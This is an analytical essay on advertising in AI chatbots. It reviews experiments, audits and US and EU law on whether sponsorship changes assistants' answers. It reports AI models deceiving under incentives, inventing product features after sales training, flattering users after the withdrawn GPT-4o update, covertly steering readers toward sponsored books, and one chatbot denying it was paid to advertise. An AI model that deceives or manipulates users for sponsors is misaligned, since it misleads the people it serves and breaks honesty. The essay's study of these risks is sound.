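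Two benchmarks from October 2026 test more general temptations. *DecepEval* (2026) compares nine frontier models in neutral situations and in versions that add pressure, incentives, opportunity or conflict. These additions made every model more deceptive, even those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. In one test from *AgentDecept* (2026), an agent with access to apps can earn a hidden bonus for bringing about a sponsor's preferred outcome, but not for merely mentioning the sponsor. Such tests will become more relevant as people let assistants make purchases for them.

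Without an instruction to favour sponsors, models may be biased against sponsored products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues gave AI agents shopping tasks. Qiu and Mei report that the agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. An honest label might therefore reduce an advertiser's sales when an AI does the buying, which would give sellers a reason to pay for something that looks like an endorsement instead.

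### Training on what buyers choose

Training changes the model itself, while an instruction applies only as long as it is in the prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. For the sales task, each model wrote two pitches for an electronics product from its Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose the pitch they would buy from. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign speeches and simulated voters, and with social media posts and simulated readers.

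The prompts always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems, which for sales meant claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", even though the product description never mentioned silicone.

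| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on comments | Largest relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +57% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Invented figures in campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Invented figures in campaign speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26% |
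| Invented figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Invented figures in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −29% |

Most of the absolute changes are small, even though the relative changes look large. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Two of the three runs of the check flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training. The evidence is much clearer for Qwen's invented figures in social media posts, which nearly tripled and rose sharply in every run.

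Llama's posts, however, contained fewer invented figures after both kinds of training. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by traits such as age and income, the results were more mixed. Misrepresentation in sales still rose with both models, from 2.44% to 3.58% in the largest case, but invented figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average. Whether a model learns to make things up seems to depend partly on what its audience rewards.

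The 6.3% increase in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing in El and Zou's abstract come from different training methods. The method that produced the larger sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms, but its sales barely increased. The results therefore don't show that models have to deceive to sell, though they suggest that training on sales alone doesn't discourage deception.

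Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and the participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The researchers treated every answer as independent, although each person gave about 25 answers and the same 49 pairs came up repeatedly, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. It also shows only that people liked the new descriptions better, which could be because they were livelier, not because they were less accurate.

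*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) similarly reports strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulations, and warns that such risks could arise wherever companies train agents to maximise financial gain. AI companies could restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI, its service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

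### A flattering assistant without any ads

Training on people's approval can go wrong in a real product, as it did with the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, praising poor ideas and validating their doubts and anger.

OpenAI later said the update had used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before the release didn't specifically measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

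As in El and Zou's experiments, the model learned from what its audience preferred and developed a bad behavior that nobody had asked for. But ChatGPT had no ads at the time, and the users who pressed the buttons weren't trying to sell anything. An assistant funded entirely by subscriptions could develop the same problem. With ad revenue, purchases would become another signal that an owner might be tempted to train on.

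The quick reversal also gives some reason to hope that such problems can be corrected, but it happened only because the change was so large that users could see it in their own conversations.

### How close are these tests to real products?

The flight experiment most closely resembles an assistant on a travel website, where the company writes the system prompt and earns a commission. View from the Wing notes that Expedia and hotel-booking sites already steer customers, but also that Google's dependence on advertising hasn't "corrupted" Google Flights. Wu and colleagues argue that both the websites and the companies that make the models should be accountable for how the chatbots behave. OpenAI's business-sponsored agents could raise the same problem.

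ChatGPT's ordinary answers are less like the ones in these experiments, because the ad system is separate from the model that writes them. Experiments in which researchers add a sponsor to the prompt can't show whether OpenAI would ever do so. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue when a user is comparing brands. A merchant may see its habit of listing alternatives or admitting that nothing suits the customer as poor salesmanship. The paper recommends that brands use separate, clearly labelled sales agents instead.

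El and Zou's experiment, in which models wrote product descriptions, most closely resembles writing the ads themselves. OpenAI can already rewrite advertisers' headlines to make ads more relevant. If a company trained such a system on clicks, it would be repeating the sales experiment with real customers. Unlike the simulated customers, who never received the product, real customers could return it if the description was false.

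Larger models might also behave differently from the two that El and Zou trained. A more capable model could find honest ways to make a product appealing, or subtler ways to mislead. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading commercial assistant, and only its owner could run one with the real training data.

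## Do sponsored conversations change what people choose?

The flight experiments measured what models recommend, but not whether people follow the recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this by asking 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose an eBook to receive. Putting sponsored books first changed few choices. When the researchers told the model to persuade people to pick a sponsored book, most people picked one.

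### Picking a book

The catalogue contained 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which retrieved five books at a time. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. That rate is a good estimate of the second term in Qiu and Mei's formula, which is how often people choose a product without any commercial intervention.

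In the two placement versions, sponsored books came first, with ordinary descriptions and no label. In the persuasion version, the researchers told the model to nudge people toward the sponsored books. A labelled version added a warning and a "Sponsored" tag, and a concealed version also told the model to hide what it was doing. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

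| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Accuracy in naming the promoted books | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
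| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

(People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.)

Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by about 41 percentage points over chance. Chat placement raised it by 7 points and search placement by 2, though the rise for search could easily be luck. The persuasion and placement versions of the chat had the same layout, so the difference came from what the model wrote. If persuasion never put anyone off a sponsored book, it changed the minds of nearly half the people who would have chosen an unsponsored one under chat placement.

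The placement result is encouraging for OpenAI's current format, which puts a labelled ad below the answer. The sponsored book was unlabelled and sat among the assistant's own recommendations, so OpenAI's ads would probably move choices even less. But 26.8% is still a third more than 20%, and most advertisers would gladly pay for that increase in sales.

The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. Each model had only about 80 participants per version, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. In the flight experiment, models responded very differently to a milder request to favour sponsors. The explicit instruction to persuade in this experiment may have made them behave more alike.

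Labels helped less than the researchers expected. The 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a drop of about 15 points, so the result doesn't show that labels do nothing. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. In some labelled conversations, the model presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Nelson made a reasonable argument that advertising can signal quality, but here the sponsorship was random, so it wasn't evidence that the book was good.

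Concealing the persuasion made it harder to notice but also weaker. Compared with chat placement, where the model wasn't persuading anyone, open persuasion led 34 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book and 12 more to notice bias. Concealed persuasion led 14 more to choose a sponsored book and 4 more to notice bias. Influence and suspicion therefore fell roughly in proportion, and the researchers could explain most of the lost influence by the model's gentler language. An owner that cared about its reputation might still prefer concealed persuasion, because barely more people noticed bias than with chat placement.

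### Did the persuaded readers lose anything?

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. People who had been through a persuasive conversation kept their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had actually convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have taken the cash.

That seems right, but being convinced of a choice doesn't make it a good one. The test measured whether participants valued the book at more than a dollar, when the important question is whether another book would have suited them better. Participants also hadn't read the book yet, so they couldn't know how good it would be to read, and they were judging it partly from a description by the model promoting it.

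About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40. Many probably didn't care much which book they chose, which would make them easier to redirect. Someone spending $900 of her own money on a dishwasher might resist more.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to the cash, and five switched from the cash to the book. The share who kept the book fell by about five points in all three persuasion versions, including the labelled one, where participants had already known about the sponsorship. Even after that drop, these groups kept their books about as often as people who had used the search page.

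The experiment is much stronger evidence that assistants can redirect people than that redirection harms them. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and they cost participants nothing extra. A reader with a clear favourite loses something if the model talks her out of it, but the loss may be small if all five books fit her request. Real sponsorship wouldn't be random, so a better test of harm would be to sponsor a clearly worse deal, such as the $80 desk lamp when the same lamp is on sale for $60.

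User ratings wouldn't have revealed the persuasion. Participants rated the overall experience 4.16 out of 5 in both the chat placement and persuasion versions, and their confidence that the book would suit them hardly differed. If an owner A/B tested those two versions on satisfaction and revenue, the persuasive one would win.

### What the models wrote about the other books

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. The models wrote descriptions of sponsored books that were 67 words longer on average, and were far more likely to praise these books in glowing terms or relate them to the reader's tastes. Provably false praise was rare and only three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, but impressive claims that nobody could check against the catalogue were 43 points more common.

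The tactics most closely associated with people choosing sponsored books made the unsponsored ones less appealing. Models added caveats, perhaps that a thriller starts slowly, or gave flat descriptions that offered no reason to want the book. The models chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so we can't be sure that the tactics caused people's choices. But the pattern matches the flight experiments, in which models mostly favoured sponsors through emphasis and omission.

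This may also explain why the labels had so little effect. A "Sponsored" tag is a warning about one description, but much of the steering was in the other four. A fact-checker would miss that steering too, because a dull summary of a good book contains no false statement.

### Ads that people take for advice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its answers and asked 179 people to use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Most people who received ads noticed the brands, but many didn't realise they were ads. One participant said the learning sites the chatbot mentioned must simply be popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for sources. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without ads.

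Some ads appeared in text written in the user's voice. One participant's cover letter came back with a passage about how much the applicant liked using Canva, a design tool. An ad like that could embarrass the person who sends the letter, even if they never buy the product.

Other participants saw a small "Sponsored" link under each reply with ads. Only about half noticed it, according to the researchers' slides for the FTC, *Ads That Talk Back*, and almost nobody clicked it. Far more asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One was angry because the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. The labelled versions also scored lower on trust. With only about 30 people in each of six groups, the exact differences are uncertain, but participants' comments make it fairly clear that many mistook ads for advice.

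Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026), in *Monetizing the Conversation*, ran two online experiments and found that adding ads to a chatbot didn't reduce satisfaction or trust. People remembered brands from ads inside the conversation but often didn't recognise them as advertising. The steady trust is therefore only partly reassuring, because people who think an ad is part of the answer have no reason to trust the assistant less for showing it.

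Survey results are more negative. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reported that 63% of the 1,085 American adults in a late January 2026 Ipsos survey said ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* surveyed 48 people and found that 65% considered ads in a model's answers unacceptable. ChatGPT had no ads at the time of either survey, so people were mostly predicting their own reactions, which people often do poorly. The experiments suggest that people would object mainly to the ads they recognised.

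There is still little evidence from live assistants. Search Engine Journal described early advertiser data from ChatGPT's pilot as limited and mixed. The later analysis for Dose covers one brand, whose ads were kept separate from the assistant's answers, so it can't show what would happen if sponsors could influence those answers.

### Showing people the instructions

More informative warnings can work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Without any notice, the conversation moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it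 would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Their views moved by only 6.3 points.

We can't tell which part of the notice worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose might make anyone suspicious, and an honest advertiser's notice wouldn't include anything so alarming. The notice could also become less effective once people had seen it many times. Still, it halved the chatbot's effect, which is far more than the AI label achieved. The equivalent for shopping would be a notice that the assistant has instructions to favour certain books and play down the rest.

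Other experiments give mixed results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that pointing out a chatbot's manipulative tactics significantly reduced its influence on people's beliefs. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a banner about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less but did little to reduce its influence. People may find it easier to resist an argument once they know its purpose than to discount praise they want to believe.

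In the experiment on manipulative tactics, people's trust in AI in general also fell, whether or not they had seen the warnings. The researchers measured this after everyone had learned about the manipulation, so learning about it may have caused the drop. If the same thing happens outside the lab, an assistant caught steering its users would also harm honest competitors.

### Facts persuade, even when some are wrong

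Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people 2.3 points more than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy moved them 1.4 points more than that same instruction.

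The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for roughly half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points. At first sight, this favors the informative view, because people seem to have responded more to reasons than to psychological targeting.

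But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Suppose one reply makes five claims, all true, and another makes twenty, sixteen of them true. The second gives the reader more true information, but also four errors the reader can't pick out. Both replies are one-sided, because the model chose every claim to support its assigned position. So a reply can contain many facts and still leave someone with a worse understanding of the issue.

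This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model pushed to produce a lot of evidence may run out of true claims and add false ones. In that case, an owner could keep much of the persuasive effect by limiting the model to verified facts, and users would be better informed than they are by the current mix of true and false claims.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the researchers attribute the gap to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to make the model better at political persuasion, so an assistant can become more persuasive as a side effect of other improvements.

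The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. Using it to choose the best of at least twelve possible replies at each turn raised the effect of two open models from about 7.3 points to 9.6. For the commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. The owner of an ad-funded assistant could train a similar model to predict purchases.

### From politics to shopping

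The size of these effects doesn't carry over directly, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved on a scale, while Salvi and colleagues measured which book people picked. A small change in opinion can reverse a close choice. If a reader would rate one book 70 out of 100 and another 68, moving the second up by three points would change her pick. This is probably part of why persuasion looked so powerful with books, and it is a reason to expect a smaller effect when people have strong preferences.

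The role of facts may differ too. The models used slightly less analytical language for sponsored books than for the others, so they seem to have relied more on enthusiasm than on evidence, which makes sense for novels. Choosing a heat pump is more like a policy question, because buyers want figures on running costs and noise, and an assistant can supply many. If the political results apply there, the most persuasive answers would be full of numbers, including wrong ones that few buyers could identify.

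Tailoring could also matter more in shopping than in politics, because products suit some people and not others. In the book experiment, people chose a sponsored book more often when it was linked to their tastes. Some of that difference may have come from matching people with books that suited them, which is what a good ad does under the informative view.

Persuasion also doesn't need to last as long to sell something. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, about 40% of the effect on their opinions remained. This fading limits the harm when only an opinion has changed, but someone who bought a dishwasher during that month would still own it.

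Unlike voters, buyers have some protection because they can return a dishwasher that is noisier than the assistant said. The seller risks much less when the assistant is lukewarm about a rival's dishwasher, because the buyer never finds out how quiet that one was.

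## Can trust, labels and law keep answers independent of ads?

Being able to return a purchase doesn't help a buyer whose assistant played down a better product. Protection against such steering has to come from promises by the assistant's owner, users who leave when answers get worse, or labels and regulators.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI published five principles for ads on 16 January 2026, before it had shown any. In four of them, it says that ads will support its mission of making AI widely available, that conversations stay private from advertisers, that users control how ads use their data, and that trust comes before revenue. The fifth is answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Under the same heading, it says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and that ads are always separate and clearly labelled.

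On a narrow reading, this means no advertiser can pay to change an answer. OpenAI commits to that much on its help page, which says advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" responses. On a broader reading, ad income also plays no part in how OpenAI trains ChatGPT or decides which version to release. The sentence about helpfulness suggests the broader reading, but the principles don't list any metrics that OpenAI keeps out of training and product tests. OpenAI executive Assad Awan has said the company ranks user trust first, then value to users, value to advertisers and revenue, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*.

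In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people dismissed few of them, but it gave no figures. To dismiss an ad, a user has to open a menu and choose to hide it, so a low rate could mean that people like the ads or that they ignore them. The trust result is more useful because it suggests that seeing ads didn't put many people off. But it can't show that answers stayed independent, because people in the book experiment were just as satisfied when the chatbot was steering them.

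### What can an outsider check?

The visible half of OpenAI's promise, that ads would be clearly separated from answers, is easy to check. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit that Emma Lurie and colleagues published in August. They created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. They found that the ads were clearly separated from the answers.

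The audit also found that accounts representing people in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have a little over a third of the odds. The researchers couldn't tell why, and OpenAI may not have intended it. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), a Brookings article by three of the researchers, also discusses who sees the ads. If the pattern holds among real users, poorer people will get more of any benefit or harm from the ads.

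The audit measured who gets ads. There doesn't seem to be a public audit of whether ads change answers, but marketing companies have published some indirect evidence. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, the data company SE Ranking found that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. If buying an ad also bought a citation, the ChatGPT figure should be much higher. This is mildly reassuring, although an answer can favour a brand without citing its website. Google's higher figure doesn't show that it favours advertisers, since companies with useful websites may advertise there more.

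The marketing agency Seer Interactive tracked 206,412 ChatGPT answers for 43 brands and drew a more alarming conclusion. It found that the pattern of brand mentions began to change 46 days before OpenAI announced ads, and called this a "smoking gun". But the change began on 1 December 2025, around the time Altman's "code red" paused work on ads. Companies change their models all the time, and the timing alone can't show that ads caused this change.

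Auditors also need something ad-free to compare ChatGPT with. One option is OpenAI's API, which lets developers send questions directly to its models and has no ads. But Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reported that although the API often cited the same websites as ChatGPT, it matched the exact pages less often. A difference between the two could therefore have nothing to do with advertising.

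A better method might be to follow brands over time. Ads are visible, so an outsider could record when a mattress brand starts advertising and compare how often answers mention it before and after. Suppose the brand goes from appearing in 10% of answers to 14%, while similar brands that don't advertise stay at 10%. One such case could be a coincidence, since companies often advertise when they launch a product, but fifty would be hard to dismiss. This test could work even if everyone gets the same model, in which case comparing accounts with and without ads wouldn't reveal the effect. It would miss a general tilt toward buying things, because that would help advertisers and their rivals alike.

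### Would users notice and leave?

An owner loses customers by steering them only if they notice it and have somewhere better to go. Visible ads haven't driven many people away so far. In a February 2026 poll of 409 people who used AI assistants, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid one, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. The poll wasn't representative, but ChatGPT also grew from about 800 million weekly users around the time ads began to over 1.2 billion by October. We can't tell from this how many more it would have had without ads.

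People who do object have alternatives. Claude has no ads, and Forrester thought Perplexity had paused its ads business. Leaving ChatGPT takes a few minutes, although someone who has spent two years telling it about her diet and her family would have to start again elsewhere. Turning ads off on the free plan is easier, but it wouldn't help her if OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers.

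Google's experience suggests that users can be slow to punish a decline in quality. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, he cited a 2020 internal study that found Google wouldn't lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. Google had about 90% of the market and paid to be the default search engine on most phones, so the result may not apply to assistants, which face stronger competition. But that competition helps only if people can tell which assistant gives better advice, and few will ask several assistants the same question and then find out which was right.

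Concern for its reputation probably deters a company more from conduct that could cause a scandal than from giving individual bad answers. If an employee leaked an instruction to favour SleepWell mattresses, users could learn of the bias without having noticed it in the answers. The assistant's owner would have less to fear from a bias that emerged from hundreds of product tests, because there might be no single document to leak.

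### What happened to labels in search

Search engines had to solve a similar problem 25 years ago. GoTo.com, which opened in 1998, sold its top results to the highest bidders and showed users the bids. Others mixed paid results with unpaid ones and often didn't make the difference clear. Google kept its ordinary results unpaid and sold separate text ads labelled "Sponsored Links".

After a complaint from the campaign group Commercial Alert, FTC staff wrote to search engines in 2002 and urged them to disclose paid results clearly. The letter cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users hadn't heard that some search engines took money to list sites more prominently. The staff wrote again in 2013 because the labels and shading around ads had become harder to notice, but neither letter imposed a penalty.

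Google's ad labels show why a second letter was necessary. Google replaced the shaded background behind its top ads with a small yellow "Ad" tag in 2013, made the tag green in 2016, and by 2020 was using plain black text on desktop. It partly reversed this trend in 2022, when it brought back the word "Sponsored", and in 2025, when it began grouping text ads under a larger heading with a button to hide them.

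In mid-2010s surveys by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, only about half of adults who used search engines could correctly identify the paid results on a page. Clearer labels helped people recognise more ads in a small lab study that FTC staff published in 2017. But Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found in 2016 that people who recognised an article as advertising thought less of it. A company that tests labels by counting clicks will therefore tend to choose ones that people miss.

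OpenAI faces the same temptation, since a fainter label under ChatGPT's answers could earn more clicks. A search page has a clear place for a label, and users can scroll past the paid results to the unpaid ones. But an assistant's answer is a single piece of writing, so if a payment made one sentence slightly less favorable to a rival's mattress, there would be no obvious place for a "Sponsored" tag. That may be why labels did so little in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

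Labels can also fail when the ad is in plain view. *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that people often miss ads in chatbot answers even when the chatbot discloses them. Tang and colleagues thought many of their participants had spotted the ads only because the chatbot behaved differently from ChatGPT, which nearly all of them had used before. They suggested letting people control ads by talking to the chatbot, as many participants had tried to do. OpenAI's "Ask ChatGPT" button is a small step in that direction. Jason Snyder, privacy counsel at the NAI, an advertising-industry body, also sees labels as only part of the question, along with how chatbots use conversations and make commercial recommendations.

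A search company can also start charging for listings that used to be free. Google ran a free product search for ten years, then announced in 2012 that only sellers who paid would appear in it. Google labelled the results as sponsored and broke no promise about its ordinary results, but shoppers who used the service to compare products saw only advertisers until Google brought back free listings in 2020.

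### What US law forbids

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which are those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC said in 2015 that native advertising, which imitates the content around it, can be deceptive if people don't realise that it is an ad, even if everything it says about the product is true.

This clearly covers some kinds of steering. If a mattress company paid to be named in an assistant's answers and the assistant's owner didn't disclose the payment, the FTC would have a strong case. FTC staff have warned companies about this because consumers "may be unduly trusting of answers from machines", as the keyboard-app company CleverType quotes on its blog. A travel website would also be taking a serious legal risk if its chatbot hid sponsorships as often as the models in the flight experiment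 did.

The FTC can also act when a company breaks a promise of independence. LendEDU, a website that compares loans, told visitors that its rankings were objective and that payments didn't affect them. The FTC alleged that lenders had paid for their positions, and in 2020 LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent of ads is a similar claim, so breaking it could be illegal even if ordinary advertising rules didn't apply.

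OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers matters most when product tests or training tilt the answers, because no advertiser has paid for a particular sentence and it is unclear whether the sentence counts as an ad. The FTC could argue that the promise misled users, but it would need the company's internal records to prove this. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company violates it.

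The FTC can demand records without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. No regulator appears to have brought a public case over paid influence in a major assistant's answers.

An Australian case against Trivago, a hotel-comparison website, suggests how legal action over an assistant's answers might go. Trivago advertised itself as a way to find cheap rooms, but its algorithm gave a lot of weight to what booking sites paid per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the offer it highlighted wasn't the cheapest. A court fined Trivago A$44.7 million in 2022, after experts examined how the algorithm worked. The case was easier to prove than one against an assistant would be, because everyone agrees on which of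 two prices for the same room is lower.

### Europe's broader rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always illegal. One is showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. Lawmakers wrote this rule with search engines and online shops in mind, but it also seems to apply to an assistant that searches for desk lamps and recommends three. The list also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content.

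Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users that something is an ad, who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. Under Article 39, the largest platforms and search engines must also keep a public archive of their ads. *Ads for Agents* mentions a framework for auditing ads under these two articles. An archive would make it much easier to follow brands over time, because it would show when each one began advertising.

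An assistant may not count as a platform or a search engine under the Act, and the archive rule applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the designation threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has been more cautious with ads in Europe than elsewhere. According to its help page, personalised ads aren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

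The AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Steering someone to a slightly less suitable lamp probably wouldn't be banned. Sending a gambler who has lost his savings to a payday lender is much more likely to be, because the Act separately bans exploiting people's social or economic situation. Under its preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself.

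### A bill to protect minors

The main proposal in the US Senate on ads in chatbots covers only children and teenagers. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports the bill, it would ban companies from advertising to minors in chatbots, profiling them, or designing chatbots with manipulative features that maximise engagement. The Senate Commerce Committee's amended text (2026) lists deceptive advertising among the harms it is meant to address.

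Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 August. EPIC reported in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee first removed a provision that would have let individuals sue. The full Senate and the House would also have to pass the bill, and if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again.

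According to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that rules only for minors encourage companies to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone to work out who is a minor. It would prefer the same protections for all users. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, so the bill would mostly turn a company policy into a legal duty, and it would not protect adults who ask for buying advice.

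### Do the rules loosen over time?

Many critics accept that OpenAI is keeping its promise now but doubt that it will last. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the week ads launched. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. She doesn't think ads are immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

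Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, which promised in its early years that users would control their data and vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the FTC found that changes Facebook had presented as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig thought the stakes were higher with ChatGPT. People have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda.

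Companies have also changed their minds about having ads at all. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* cites Google and Netflix, which both criticised advertising before coming to rely on it. Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026).

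Altman had made the case for ads a few days before Hitzig's essay, in response to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which showed chatbots interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to bring AI to "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions" (Fortune, 2026) and would never run ads like those in the commercials: "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that" (full statement in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*). His argument is convincing for ads that blatant, but much less so for influence that users can't reject because they can't see it.

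OpenAI's own pages allow a rough test of Hitzig's prediction over the first eight months.

| | January or February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which ad comes first | The one most relevant to the chat | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other things |
| Where ads appear | Below the answer | Also during image generation, as a test |
| Topics kept free of ads | "Health, mental health or politics" | "Personal health, mental health, or politics" |
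| Cost of turning ads off on the free plan | Fewer messages | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools |
| Influence of ads on answers | None | None |

OpenAI also now accepts some health and finance advertisers but still keeps their ads out of personal health conversations. Southern, in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), counted four changes to the rules between March and August. OpenAI had said from the start that its ads would evolve, and some of the changes are small. The word "personal" might make no difference, or it might allow ads next to a general question about vitamins. But every change in the table either gives advertisers more room or makes ads costlier to avoid. OpenAI's promise about answers hasn't changed. Similarly, Google repeatedly changed its search labels and layout while its ordinary results stayed unpaid.

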